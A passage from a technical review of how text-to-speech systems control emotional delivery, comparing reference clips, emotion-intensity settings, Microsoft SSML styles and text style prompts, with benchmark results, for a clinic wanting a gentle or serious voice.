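The system of Habib and colleagues comes closer. It applies the same idea without a bank of tokens, by reserving one internal variable for a labelled attribute. Their actors read in a happy, sad or angry voice, each at low and high arousal. The low-arousal happy setting fits the profile of a gentle delivery fairly well, at least on those two scales. When the system had only 30 minutes of labelled speech, about 1% of the data, a classifier recognized the requested state in its output well above chance, though less accurately than when the system had more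 labels.

Gao and colleagues used a still more useful label, "soft". They marked 7% of their recordings as happy, sad, neutral, angry, rushed or soft, and trained a classifier to estimate the style of the rest. The style embedding in their system is a list of six proportions, so a developer can request softness by putting 0.95 on "soft" and 0.01 on each of the others. In 330 comparisons, listeners matched a sample to another in the same style 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the styles sounded different, but Gao and colleagues reported no separate result for "soft" and did not ask listeners whether it sounded kind.

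Of these systems, that one seems the most likely to give the clinic an acceptable reading, because somebody would have recorded soft speech and labelled it. The developer would then essentially be using a named style control, which mostly removes the appeal of doing without labels.

### Reference clips in current synthesizers

The idea that has lasted is controlling speech with a recording, now usually called a reference clip. Skerry-Ryan and colleagues described this as a "say it like this" task. On a scale from −3 to 3, their raters judged speech made with a reference to be 0.9 to 1.6 points closer to the reference's prosody than ordinary synthesis, depending on the voices.

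They also found that a reference clip transfers some of its speaker's voice along with the style, a problem that persists in newer systems. A female voice following a male recording sounded like a woman imitating someone with a deeper voice. A speaker-identification model classified the output as the reference speaker 61% of the time and as the intended speaker only 21%. By ear, though, the samples sounded much more like the intended speaker, so the test probably exaggerates the problem.

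Many current synthesizers are zero-shot, meaning they can imitate a person's voice from a short clip without having trained on that person. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) notes that the clip supplies both identity and prosody, so a clip with little intonation can make the new speech flat even when the text calls for expression. A clinic that picks a clip for its voice is therefore also picking a delivery, perhaps without realizing it. The clip can also interfere with other controls. *FlexiVoice* (2026) reports that its model followed emotional instructions well when the clip was neutral, but less well when the clip expressed a different emotion from the one requested, and that the model needed further training to reduce this interference.

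Some researchers use two clips, one for the voice and one for the style. *FC-TTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent, independent control of both this way. According to *E3-System* (2026), two-clip systems often make the voice less like the intended speaker's when they transfer an intense emotion, and competing systems that match the style well often carry over some of the voice from the style clip. A gentle delivery isn't intense, so it may change the speaker's voice less, but neither paper tests this.

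The clinic can avoid most of the difficulty by recording the same person for both purposes. A voice actor could read a few ordinary sentences gently and a few seriously, in the same quiet room, and the clinic could save the best clips as "gentle" and "serious". A language model can then choose a clip by its name. This is still a lookup table, but it is much better than a list of token numbers because the clinic can request the clips it wants, and the gentle clip will still sound gentle after the synthesizer is replaced. The new synthesizer may copy the clip more or less faithfully than the old one, so someone should listen to its output again. The clinic also needs another recording for each new delivery.

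## How well do emotion labels with an intensity setting work?

Emotion labels suit a language model that plans the delivery, because it can pick a word such as "calm" from a list without any information about the synthesizer's internal vectors. The clinic would probably want a low intensity setting, since its line needs only a little feeling.

### From a label to a way of speaking

A synthesizer that accepts emotion labels learns from recordings that people have sorted by emotion. In the simplest design, it stores one style embedding for each label. During training, it receives a sentence and the embedding for that sentence's label, and training adjusts the embedding and the rest of the synthesizer to bring the output closer to the recording. When a developer later sends text with the label "sad", the synthesizer looks up the sad embedding.

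A single embedding represents every sad recording, so it tends towards their average. If some speakers sounded tearful and others subdued, the label produces something in between. Zhou, Sisman and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion Intensity and its Control for Emotional Voice Conversion*, criticize earlier systems for learning such averaged patterns, because real emotional speech varies so much in intensity.

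The easiest remedy is to multiply the embedding by a number, as developers could do with style tokens. But the synthesizer was never trained on scaled embeddings, so half of the sad embedding may not produce mild sadness. Training on the intensity of each recording would be better, but most speech collections don't label it. All the experiments on learned intensity below use the Emotional Speech Database (ESD), which has the same sentences in neutral, happy, angry, sad and surprised voices but no ratings of how strong the emotion is in each recording.

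### Learning intensity when nobody has rated it

Zhou and colleagues get around this with relative attributes, a method from computer vision. They assume that neutral speech has an emotional intensity of zero, so any sad recording must be sadder than any neutral one. A computer can then learn a scale for sadness from the labels alone.

Let *x* be a list of acoustic measurements of a recording. Zhou and colleagues use 384 of them, including pitch and energy (roughly, loudness). The score of the recording is

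*r*(*x*) = *Wx*

where *W* holds one weight for each measurement, so the score is a weighted sum. Training looks for weights that meet two conditions:

- If *a* is a sad recording and *b* a neutral one, *Wx*ₐ should exceed *Wx*ᵦ by at least 1.
- If both recordings are sad, or both are neutral, their scores should be equal.

Real recordings won't satisfy every condition at once, so training minimizes the violations:

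½‖*W*‖² + *C*(Σ*ξ*² + Σ*γ*²)

Here *ξ* is how far a sad–neutral pair falls short of the required gap of 1, and *γ* is the difference between the scores of a pair that should be equal. The first term keeps the weights small, and *C* sets how much the violations count relative to that term. Zhou and colleagues train a separate function for each emotion and rescale its scores to run from 0 to 1.

As an invented example, suppose we measure only syllable length and loudness, both in standard deviations from the speaker's average. Training for "sad" produces the weights (2, −1), so longer syllables raise the score and louder speech lowers it. The lowest score in the collection is −0.5 and the highest is 4.5, so a score of *r* becomes (*r* + 0.5) / 5 after rescaling.

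| Recording | Syllable length | Loudness | Score *r*(*x*) | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mildly sad | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Very sad | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

Both sad recordings score more than 1 above the neutral one, so neither pair adds to the violations. The two sad recordings should score the same but differ by 2, which adds 4 to Σ*γ*².

The system then trains on the recordings with their labels and rescaled scores, here "sad, 0.4" and "sad, 0.8". A small network turns each score into an intensity embedding, which goes into the decoder with the emotion embedding. After training, the developer can set the intensity to any number from 0 to 1.

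This is a clever way to avoid manual grading, but training pushes all sad recordings towards the same score, so the differences between them are only those that training failed to remove. A setting of 0.8 should sound sadder than 0.4, but there is no reason to expect it to sound twice as sad.

The scale can also give different deliveries the same score. If a nurse reads the clinic's line gently, with syllables 0.5 standard deviations longer and loudness 0.5 lower, the reading gets exactly the same score as the mildly sad recording. With 384 measurements, the function is more likely to distinguish them, but its training only compares sad speech with neutral speech and doesn't reward it for distinguishing sad speech from gentle speech.

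### Do listeners hear the intensity?

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in Emovox, a voice conversion system that changes the emotion of an existing recording. They say the same design could in theory work for text-to-speech, but they didn't try it. They trained Emovox first on about 30 hours of ordinary speech, then on one male speaker's ESD recordings, with about 12 minutes for each emotion.

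The researchers converted five neutral sentences into angry, happy and sad speech at intensities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Eighteen listeners, all native Chinese speakers proficient in English, picked the most and least expressive of the three versions. For all three emotions, most chose 0.9 as the most expressive and 0.1 as the least. When the researchers replaced the learned scale with a simple multiplier on the emotion embedding, the setting still worked for anger and happiness but not for sadness. This matters to the clinic because a gentle delivery is closer to sadness than to anger or happiness.

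Higher settings for anger and happiness raised the pitch, made it vary more and increased the energy. Higher settings for sadness mainly slowed the speech. The pitch range barely changed and the energy rose slightly, which doesn't support the assumption that a stronger sad setting will make a voice softer. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from plots of example sentences.

In *PROEMO*, Zhang, Mehrish and colleagues (2025) applied the method to text-to-speech with ten English speakers. They trained a ranking function for each speaker as well as each emotion, because speakers express emotion differently. They also had GPT-4 adjust the synthesizer's predicted pitch, energy and duration, first for the whole sentence and then word by word. For example, if the synthesizer predicts 0.4 seconds for "today", GPT-4 might lengthen the whole sentence by a factor of 1.1 and this word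 by a further 1.2, giving about 0.53 seconds. The researchers limited each duration factor to between 0.74 and 1.34, because changes in duration harmed the speech more than changes in energy did.

Twenty people with expertise in speech or language technology then listened to 16 sentences, each at low, medium and high intensity. They identified the level correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That is a decent result for three levels, but the test is partly circular because the ranking function also determined which answers counted as correct.

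In *PROEMO*, a classifier recognized the intended emotion in 24.7% of the speech from a synthesizer with no emotion input, about what guessing among four emotions would give. When GPT-4 adjusted the pitch, energy and duration of this speech, the figure rose to only 29.7%. Giving the synthesizer an emotion input, without GPT-4, raised it to 76.2%. This suggests that voice quality or finer timing carried much of the emotion. A developer who tries to create a gentle voice with only rate and pitch controls may run into the same limit.

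Adding the intensity input reduced the classifier's accuracy slightly, to 74.8%. Word-level adjustments then raised it to 79.7%, but adding sentence-level adjustments lowered it to 77.1%. Listeners still preferred the version with both adjustments, rating it 3.73 out of 5 for expressiveness and naturalness, compared with 3.41 for word-level adjustments alone and 3.19 for neither.

### Setting single words instead of the whole sentence

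A label usually applies to a whole utterance. In *CoCoEmo*, Wang and colleagues give the example "I'm glad you came, but I wish it weren't so late", which a person might say in a warm but slightly frustrated tone. A synthesizer given the label "happy" will typically sound cheerful throughout. The clinic has similar lines, such as "Your scan was clear, but we need to repeat the blood test."

In *Hierarchical Emotion Prediction and Control in Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Inoue, Zhou and colleagues (2024) controlled emotion intensity at three levels: the utterance, the word and the phoneme (a single speech sound). They cut each training recording into segments at every level and scored the segments with ranking functions that contrast each emotion with all other speech, including other emotions, rather than only with neutral speech. The synthesizer predicts the intensities from the text, and the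 user can overwrite any of them, so a sentence might begin with joy and end with sorrow.

Inoue and colleagues raised the intensity of each emotion from 0 to 1 and measured the change as a share of the starting value. They did this for the whole utterance, for five randomly chosen words, or for 20 randomly chosen phonemes. These are the results for "sad" after the synthesizer had trained further on ESD.

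| Level of the sad setting | Duration | Average pitch | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance | +0.4% | +1.7% | +2.2% |
| Words | +27.8% | +9.0% | −10.0% |
| Phonemes | +51.9% | −7.1% | −38.4% |
| Words and phonemes | +125.9% | +1.2% | −51.8% |

The utterance setting, which most developers would choose, had almost no effect. Changing words and phonemes together slowed the speech too much. If the clinic's entire four-second line stretched by 126%, it would last about nine seconds, whereas at the oncology clinicians' pace it would last 4.8 seconds. The word-level setting is closest to a usable amount of slowing, even at full intensity.

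A weakness of this design is that it predicts the three levels separately, so a sad setting for the utterance does not directly affect the settings of its words. In *Multi-Step Prediction and Control of Hierarchical Emotion Distribution in Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Inoue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead predict the levels in order. They use the utterance's intensities to predict those of the words, and the words' intensities to predict those of the phonemes. When the researchers turned up one emotion for the utterance, its predicted intensity also rose in the words and, less consistently, in the phonemes.

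In a test of the word-level control, 20 listeners compared versions of sentences in which three words had an intensity of 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0. Depending on the emotion, they chose the 1.0 version as the most expressive 74 to 86% of the time and the 0.0 version as the least expressive 63 to 81% of the time. For a competing system, MsEmoTTS, the figures were 47 to 72% and 21 to 42%. The better system is still not fully dependable, since listeners chose its full-intensity version as the least expressive 5 to 21% of the time.

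Predicting the levels in order also made the speech sound a little more natural. The average rating rose from 50.7 to 54.0 out of 100 with one way of connecting the predictor to the synthesizer, and from 52.2 to 53.2 with another, which is well within the margin of error. Real recordings scored 79.4. The synthesizer, FastSpeech 2, is an older design than the two-stage ones now in common use, so its low ratings reflect its age more than the intensity settings.

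In the 2025 system, a stronger sad setting made the speech longer and its pitch lower and steadier. Happiness raised the average pitch, anger produced sharper peaks in energy, and surprise raised both pitch and energy peaks. Slower speech is the only consistent effect of the sad setting across Emovox and the two hierarchical systems, except that the utterance-level setting in the 2024 system had almost no effect. The effects on pitch and loudness depend on the system and the level, so a developer has to measure them for the synthesizer in use.

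### Eight emotions and a limit on strength

IndexTTS2, a more recent synthesizer with the two-stage design, replaces the single label with eight numbers for the intensities of happy, angry, sad, afraid, disgusted, melancholic, surprised and calm, in that order. A developer can choose a mixture and then multiply it by an overall strength. For example, 80% calm and 20% happy at a strength of 0.5 gives 0.4 for calm, 0.1 for happy and 0 for the rest.

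Wang and colleagues compared this vector with their own method, which changes the synthesizer's internal activations. They set the vector's strength to 0.6 because higher values had sometimes made the speech harder to understand or less like the intended speaker. They also tried strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, with mixtures of emotions taken from human ratings of two emotional speech collections, CREMA-D and IEMOCAP. In the results below, target probability is the probability an emotion classifier assigned to the requested emotion, and voice similarity is how closely the voice in the output matches a recording of the intended speaker.

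| Collection | Strength | Target probability | Voice similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.865 | 5.74% |
| CREMA-D | 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.850 | 5.74% |
| CREMA-D | 0.8 | 0.246 | 0.830 | 5.80% |
| IEMOCAP | 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.882 | 5.24% |
| IEMOCAP | 0.6 | 0.296 | 0.854 | 4.74% |
| IEMOCAP | 0.8 | 0.302 | 0.833 | 4.74% |

Similarity to the speaker's voice hardly changes as the strength first increases, then falls faster above about 0.5. This is plausibly because pitch and voice quality express both emotion and identity, so a synthesizer can't change them enough to sound very angry without also sounding less like the speaker. If the clinic's assistant used a strong setting on one line and none on the next, it might sound like two slightly different people, although a drop of this size in the similarity score doesn't prove that callers would notice.

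The loss of intelligibility is much less clear. On average, the word error rate stayed flat for CREMA-D and fell for IEMOCAP. Wang and colleagues report a loss only in some cases, which may not show up in an average. The cap of 0.6 therefore looks like a sensible precaution based mostly on changes to the speaker's voice, and it may not be the right limit for another synthesizer or emotion.

The effect of a higher strength also depends on the collection. For CREMA-D, going from 0.6 to 0.8 raised the target probability by about half. For IEMOCAP, it made almost no difference, so the developer would lose some of the speaker's voice for almost no benefit.

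None of this covers calm speech, the setting the clinic would want most. The requested mixtures contained happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and neutral speech. A calm voice may preserve the speaker's identity better, but somebody would have to test that.

### "Gentle" and "serious" in Microsoft's list

The five ESD categories include neither gentleness nor seriousness, and the closest of IndexTTS2's eight emotions is "calm". The relative-attribute method defines the intensity of "neutral" as zero, so "neutral" is a poor fallback for a developer who wants to adjust intensity.

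Commercial lists of labels can be longer. Microsoft's speech service adds named speaking styles to SSML, the markup language for speech synthesizers. Its *Customize voice and sound with SSML* lists 34 styles, including "gentle" and "serious", the two the clinic is looking for.

The "gentle" style is mild, polite and pleasant, with lower pitch and vocal energy. This fits the working profile of a gentle delivery well. The definition doesn't mention pace, so the developer should check whether the style slows the line and, if it doesn't, set the rate separately in SSML.

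Microsoft defines its "serious" style as "a strict and commanding tone" and adds that the speaker often sounds stiffer and much less relaxed, with a firm cadence. The style is therefore stern rather than grave, and would probably make the clinic's line sound like an order. A planner that knows only the names of the styles could easily choose this one for a grave line, so its instructions need to include the definitions.

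For a serious delivery, "calm" is probably a better choice. Microsoft describes it as cool, collected and composed, with more uniform pitch and prosody than other speech. The professional narration style, which has an objective tone, might also work. "Empathetic", which expresses care and understanding, is a possible alternative to "gentle", but its definition gives no acoustic detail. "Affectionate" is warm, but Microsoft describes it as having higher pitch and more vocal energy, which make it less gentle.

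The intensity setting for these styles, called styledegree, runs from 0.01 to 2. The default is 1, and Microsoft describes 2 as double the default intensity, without a unit that would tell a developer how much quieter or lower in pitch "gentle" becomes. A slightly reduced gentle setting for the clinic's line looks like this:

```xml
<mstts:express-as style="gentle" styledegree="0.8">
    Your results are back, and the doctor would like to see you today.
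</mstts:express-as>
```

Setting a style and degree may still produce an ordinary reading. Only some of Microsoft's voices support styles, and the available styles vary by voice. If the style is invalid, the service ignores the whole element and speaks neutrally. If the voice doesn't support the degree, the service ignores the number. A transcript would not reveal either failure, so developers should first look up the voice's supported styles through Microsoft's API and then listen to the result.

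The table compares how a developer might request the two deliveries with each set of labels. The IndexTTS2 values are starting points for a listening test.

| Set of labels | Gentle delivery | Serious delivery |
|---|---|---|
| ESD's five emotions | Neutral | Neutral |
| IndexTTS2's eight emotions | Calm 0.4, happy 0.1 | Calm 0.3 |
| Microsoft's named styles | "gentle" at 0.8 to 1 | "calm" at 1, not "serious" |

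Requests for a gentle delivery and a serious one are identical in the ESD labels, so the difference can't reach the synthesizer even if the planner correctly marks one line as gentle and another as serious.

### Acted emotion and missing warmth

In most collections of labelled speech, people perform emotions on request, often saying the same sentence in each one. Repeating the sentence helps researchers isolate the effect of the emotion, but a synthesizer trained on these performances learns how performers act sad, which may be more obvious than how sad people sound. Wang and colleagues warn that biases in labelled data could lead to stereotyped emotion, though they don't measure this.

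Their experiment with IndexTTS2 does show a hint of the problem. They compared the emotion in each synthesized IEMOCAP line with that in the human recording it was meant to match. This similarity fell from 0.891 at a strength of 0.1 to 0.839 at 0.8, while the classifier's confidence in the requested emotion rose. The emotion seems to have become easier to recognize but less like the way the person had actually spoken. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for other results on IEMOCAP, where the emotions are subtler and strong control can overshoot.

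Some training methods may encourage this. Zhou and colleagues penalized Emovox whenever a speech emotion recognizer failed to identify the intended emotion. Listeners found the converted speech closer to real emotional recordings when training included this penalty and a related one. But typical performances are presumably the easiest for a recognizer to identify, and a quiet, gentle delivery has little to gain from sounding typical.

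An intensity setting can also make a voice louder or livelier without making it warmer. A developer who wants more warmth might turn up "happy", but in Emovox that raised the pitch, the pitch movement and the energy, all of which work against a gentle delivery. The listening tests would not have revealed a lack of warmth, because no one asked listeners whether the speaker sounded kind. Zhou and colleagues and Inoue and colleagues asked which version was more expressive, and Zhang and colleagues asked people to rank intensity. The studies provide good evidence that listeners can hear a difference between a low and a high setting, but almost none about whether either would comfort a patient.

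Word-level settings are the most direct way to handle a sentence that mixes emotions, but they are uncommon outside research. Microsoft applies its styles to whole sentences, so a clinic would have to rewrite "Your scan was clear, but we need to repeat the blood test" as two sentences and give each its own style. The doctor who approved the original wording would then need to approve the new version.

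A clinic with some resources could create the missing label itself. In 2024, Microsoft's *Customize voice and sound with SSML* described custom voices that can learn a style from the customer's own recordings, and it included an example that sets the degree of such a style. The amount of speech needed may be manageable, since Emovox performed about as well with 100 sentences per emotion as with 300, although its timing became much worse with only 50. The clinic's actor would then need to read perhaps 100 sentences gently and 100 neutrally, in addition to the recordings required for the underlying voice.

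The actor's performance would matter a lot, because a relative-attribute scale measures whatever differs between the two sets of recordings. If the gentle readings are mainly quieter, a higher setting will make the clinic's voice quieter, and patients on a poor phone line may find it harder to hear.

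## How closely do synthesizers follow a style described in words?

With a style prompt, the developer is not limited to a fixed list of labels. The clinic can write "speak softly and kindly, a little slower than usual" and send that sentence to the synthesizer with the line about the results. A planner can also write the prompt, since language models are good at writing sentences. The synthesizer then has to turn the prompt into pitch, loudness and timing, and there are two main ways to build a synthesizer that can do this.

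### Turning a description into a style embedding

The older method converts the description into a style embedding. In *PromptStyle* (2023), the system first learns a space of style embeddings from recordings, much as a style-token model does. It then trains on recordings paired with written descriptions to connect the descriptions' meanings to points in that space.

*InstructTTS* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 44 hours of Mandarin speech from seven speakers. Each recording had five descriptions, written by different annotators. The annotators chose one word for the emotion and one for its strength, then wrote a full sentence about the style. The researchers asked them to ignore what the speaker was saying.

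1. A text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, trains on ordinary Chinese text. Further training on labelled pairs of sentences improves how well its vectors capture meaning.
2. The encoder learns to match each description with the right recording among several wrong ones.
3. The researchers freeze the encoder and train the synthesizer. A second network extracts a style embedding from each recording, and training pulls this embedding towards the one for the recording's description.
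4. When a developer sends a prompt, there is no recording, so the description's embedding takes its place.

The second step is what ties words to sounds. Suppose *s*₁ is the similarity between a description and its own recording, and *s*₂ to *s*ₙ are its similarities to the wrong ones. Leaving out a scaling constant, the standard form of the loss is

loss = −log( exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)) )

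Suppose the right recording has a similarity of 2 and two wrong ones have similarities of 1 and 0. The fraction is then about 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the right recording had a similarity of 0 and the wrong ones had 2 and 1, the loss would be 2.41. Training reduces the loss, so it moves a description's vector towards the speech it describes and away from other speech.

After this training, a search of the test set ranked the right recording first 15.6% of the time and among the first ten 63.7% of the time. This result is better than it looks, because a description such as "sad and quiet" fits many recordings. That overlap also suggests that a description picks out a range of deliveries.

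At least 20 people rated how well each sample of synthesized speech fitted its prompt. The two main versions of InstructTTS averaged 4.22 and 4.32 out of 5, compared with 4.65 for human recordings and 3.85 for a baseline. The baseline used the same style encoder, so its lower score reflects its older method of generating audio. The test recordings, about six minutes in total, came from the same collection as the training data. The results are therefore good evidence that InstructTTS works for the speakers and kinds of description in that collection, but weaker evidence that it works for others.

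### Putting the instruction in the model's context

Newer synthesizers often skip the separate style embedding. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) describes one that uses a pre-trained text model as the basis for its speech language model and accepts instructions about emotion, accent and role. According to *INSTRUCTTTSEVAL* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the style prompt goes before the text to be spoken. The model then continues the sequence with audio tokens.

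If *d* is the description, *x* the text and *z*₁ to *z*ₜ the audio tokens, the model estimates

*p*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ | *d*, *x*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *d*, *x*) × *p*(*z*₂ | *d*, *x*, *z*₁) × … × *p*(*z*ₜ | *d*, *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁)

The description appears in every factor, so "softly" can influence every audio token in the clinic's line.

A written description has some advantages over a single vector. It can specify a change partway through the line, such as a plain beginning and a softer end. The pre-trained text model has also learned that "tender" and "gentle" are close in meaning, so an unusual word may still work. And the instruction reaches the speech language model, which *CoCoEmo* found to be the main source of emotional prosody in CosyVoice2.

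But a model can learn from text that "gentle" resembles "tender" without learning how a gentle or tender voice sounds. To learn that, it needs recordings that somebody has described.

### Captions limit what a prompt can mean

Both methods depend on captions, the written descriptions that accompany training recordings. Huang and colleagues compare several public caption datasets and find that most build their captions from a short list of features. People or classifiers label each recording, and a language model then rewrites the labels as a fluent sentence. The 330-hour *TextrolSpeech* dataset (2023), for example, has five style factors, which Huang and colleagues list as gender, pitch, speed, volume and emotion.

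Suppose a nurse reads a sentence gently, and her recording is labeled female, low pitch, slow, quiet and neutral. The caption might be "A woman speaks slowly in a low, quiet voice." A bored receptionist's recording could easily get the same labels and caption, so a synthesizer trained on these captions can't learn from them that the nurse sounded gentle and the receptionist sounded bored.

*TextrolSpeech* provides 500 different descriptions for each style, which should help a synthesizer cope with different wordings but doesn't add any styles. For example, two genders, three levels each of pitch, speed and volume, and eight emotions would give 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 432 styles, even if 500 descriptions of each brought the total to 216,000 sentences. (The numbers of levels and emotions are invented.) A prompt containing "gentle" would probably get the delivery whose captions used the most similar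 words, which might be "quiet" or "sad".

PromptTTS, an early prompt-based system, relied on captions of this kind. *Towards Controllable Speech Synthesis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) says that PromptTTS prompts describe five attributes. Yang and colleagues quote one from its dataset, "He sadly turns down his volume, pitch and speed". Their own annotators wrote more freely, and one described joy mixed with pride. Free captions can record a difference between gentle and bored speech if the annotator hears it and writes it down, but they take much more work.

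Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *PromptTTS++*, pointed out that earlier prompts covered little about a speaker beyond pitch, speed and energy, so they had people describe voices with words such as "young" and "muffled". PromptTTS 2 uses an extra network to model the variation that any prompt leaves out. A developer who doesn't specify the pace should therefore expect the synthesizer to set one.

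### Can listeners hear small differences in a prompt?

In *Do You Hear What I Mean?*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested how well five synthesizers follow fine distinctions. The synthesizers were two sizes of Parler-TTS, PromptTTS++, UniAudio and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. The researchers wrote prompts for eight neutral transcripts of everyday conversation and collected more than 60,000 listener ratings, creating a dataset called E-VOC. Because the words were neutral, listeners had to rely mostly on the voice, as they would with the clinic's line.

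One task used the adverbs "slightly", "very" and "extremely", and only gpt-4o-mini-tts reliably turned them into ordered steps of loudness, pitch, speaking rate and emotional intensity. The Parler models varied little in loudness, and PromptTTS++ hardly varied at all.

Another task used sets of five adjectives ordered by strength, such as "satisfied", "content", "happy", "overjoyed" and "ecstatic" for happiness. With gpt-4o-mini-tts, listeners heard the intensity rise smoothly across the happiness set. With the other systems, neighbouring adjectives often produced speech that sounded much the same, and with UniAudio a middling adjective sometimes sounded more intense than a strong one.

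These results are averages, and individual listeners often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when raters always agree, was only 0.17 for the adverbs and 0.23 for the adjectives. Averaging thousands of ratings can still put the words in the right order, but one patient hearing one call might not notice the difference between "slightly sad" and "very sad".

Lin and colleagues also asked the synthesizers to stress a particular word. Listeners identified the intended word 26.5% of the time for gpt-4o-mini-tts, compared with the roughly 14% expected from guessing. The Parler models and PromptTTS++ scored between 13.0% and 15.2%, so their prompts had essentially no effect. UniAudio scored 4.0%.

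Raters often misjudged emphasis even in human speech. They correctly labelled only 41.1% of the recordings with known emphasis that the researchers included as a check. The 26.5% result is still poor, but it is fairer to compare it with about 41% than with 100%. For the clinic, a prompt is therefore an unreliable way to control whether "today" sounds urgent.

All five synthesizers also tended to sound like adults, whatever age the prompt specified. When the prompt for gpt-4o-mini-tts specified a child, only 7 of 180 ratings were "child" and 121 were "adult". This wouldn't matter for the clinic, but it shows that a prompt may not override the voice a developer has selected. Lin and colleagues didn't test "gentle" or "serious".

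### Prompts based on film and television

InstructTTSEval, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, uses much longer and more complicated prompts. The researchers took 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese clips, mostly from film and television, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe 12 features of each voice, including pitch, speed, clarity and emotion. They used the descriptions to make three tasks.

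- In acoustic-parameter specification, the prompt lists all 12 features.
- In descriptive-style directive, GPT-4o rewrites the list as ordinary prose and leaves some features out.
- In role-play, the prompt gives only a character or a scene, such as a nervous applicant in an interview, and the synthesizer has to infer the voice.

A Gemini model then judged whether each synthesized clip matched its prompt. The table gives the percentage of English clips that passed.

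| Source of the speech | Listed features | Prose description | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human clips | 96.2 | 89.4 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3 | 93.8 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.6 | 86.0 | 67.2 |
| Hume | 83.0 | 75.3 | 54.3 |
| gpt-4o-mini-tts | 76.4 | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| PromptTTS (a reproduction) | 64.3 | 47.2 | 31.4 |
| Parler-TTS-mini | 63.4 | 48.7 | 28.6 |
| VoxInstruct | 54.9 | 57.0 | 39.3 |

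Every system scored lowest on role-play, as did the human clips, so part of the drop comes from the prompts or the judge. Dividing each score by the human score roughly corrects for this. After the correction, gpt-4o-mini-tts stays at about 80% in all three tasks, while PromptTTS falls from 67% with listed features to 53% with prose and 47% with role-play. That fall would be expected from a system whose captions covered five attributes, although the test doesn't establish the cause.

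Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the human actors in two tasks, but its scores may be inflated. Huang and colleagues warn that language models tend to favour their own outputs. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the prose and role-play prompts without hearing the clips, so a synthesizer that follows a prompt closely could fit it better than the original actor does.

The judge was fairly reliable on concrete prompts but much less so on role-play. Huang and colleagues compared its judgments with the majority view of three people on a set of clips of human speech, half of them paired with the wrong prompt. Guessing would give about 50% agreement. In English, the judge agreed with people on 86% of listed-feature prompts and 78% of prose prompts, but only about 66% of role-play prompts.

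The choice of clips is a bigger problem for the clinic. To select for expressive speech, the benchmark includes only clips that scored above 0.8 for both arousal and dominance, but a gentle delivery should be low on both. The benchmark is useful for predicting whether a synthesizer can sound panicked or furious on request, but probably of little use for predicting whether it can sound kind.

### How MINT-Bench scores a synthesizer

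A newer benchmark, *MINT-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), has prompts for ten languages, with 890 in English. The personality traits in these prompts include "gentle", "serious", "calm" and "warm", but the published scores don't separate them.

Scoring has three stages.

1. A speech recognizer transcribes the audio. Let *p* be the share of samples whose word error rate is below a threshold, which is 3.63% for English. The check leaves out accents and unusual vocal sounds, because they confuse the recognizer.
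2. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview listens to each sample and gives it 1 (bad), 2 (so-so) or 3 (good) for following the prompt. The instruction-following score is *p* times the average.
3. A sample that got 3 can earn one extra point for sounding natural and another for being expressive. The combined score adds *p* times the average number of extra points, so it can reach 5.

Suppose ten samples get five 3s, three 2s and two 1s, and *p* is 0.9. The average is 2.3, so the instruction-following score is 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07. If the five best samples receive six extra points in total, the combined score is 2.07 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 2.61.

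The instruction-following score is probably the better guide for the clinic. A sample needs clear variation to earn the expressiveness point, but a serious delivery should have little pitch movement, so a good one might well fail to earn it.

The first two columns of scores below cover all the English prompts. The other three cover particular kinds of prompt and use the combined score.

| Synthesizer | Instruction following (up to 3) | Combined (up to 5) | Label wording | Sentence wording | Scenario |
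|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.44 | 3.66 | 3.74 | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.39 | 3.45 | 3.49 | 3.64 | 3.26 |
| ElevenLabs-ttv-v3 | 2.23 | 3.12 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.95 |
| Qwen3TTS | 2.12 | 2.94 | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.97 |
| MiniMax-Speech-2.7 | 1.95 | 2.62 | 2.85 | 2.65 | 3.00 |
| Hume-Octave1 | 1.86 | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.56 |
| gpt-4o-mini-tts | 1.69 | 2.15 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 1.89 |
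| Parler-TTS Large | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.85 | 1.03 |

A synthesizer that ignored every prompt but pronounced the words correctly would score about 1 for instruction following. The 1.69 for gpt-4o-mini-tts is only about 0.7 above that, and the 2.44 for Gemini 2.5 Flash could still include many failures.

The label column shows results for prompts like "Emotion: Happy", and the sentence column shows results for prompts like "Speak in a cheerful tone." Chen and colleagues call the label a tag, but it is part of the prompt, not a bracketed cue in the text. Of the 13 systems with English results, seven did better with sentences and six with labels, and the average difference was almost zero. A developer using gpt-4o-mini-tts should probably write a sentence, since that system scored 2.42 with sentences and 2.07 with labels. Labels may work slightly better with Qwen3TTS or MiniMax-Speech-2.7.

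Some of the harder prompts, called "layered" prompts, describe an outward manner with a different feeling underneath, such as pretending to be indifferent while caring deeply. A clinic might want a mild version of this, such as a composed voice with some concern in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.94 on these prompts and gpt-4o-mini-tts scored 2.19. There are only 32 such prompts in English, so small differences between systems mean little.

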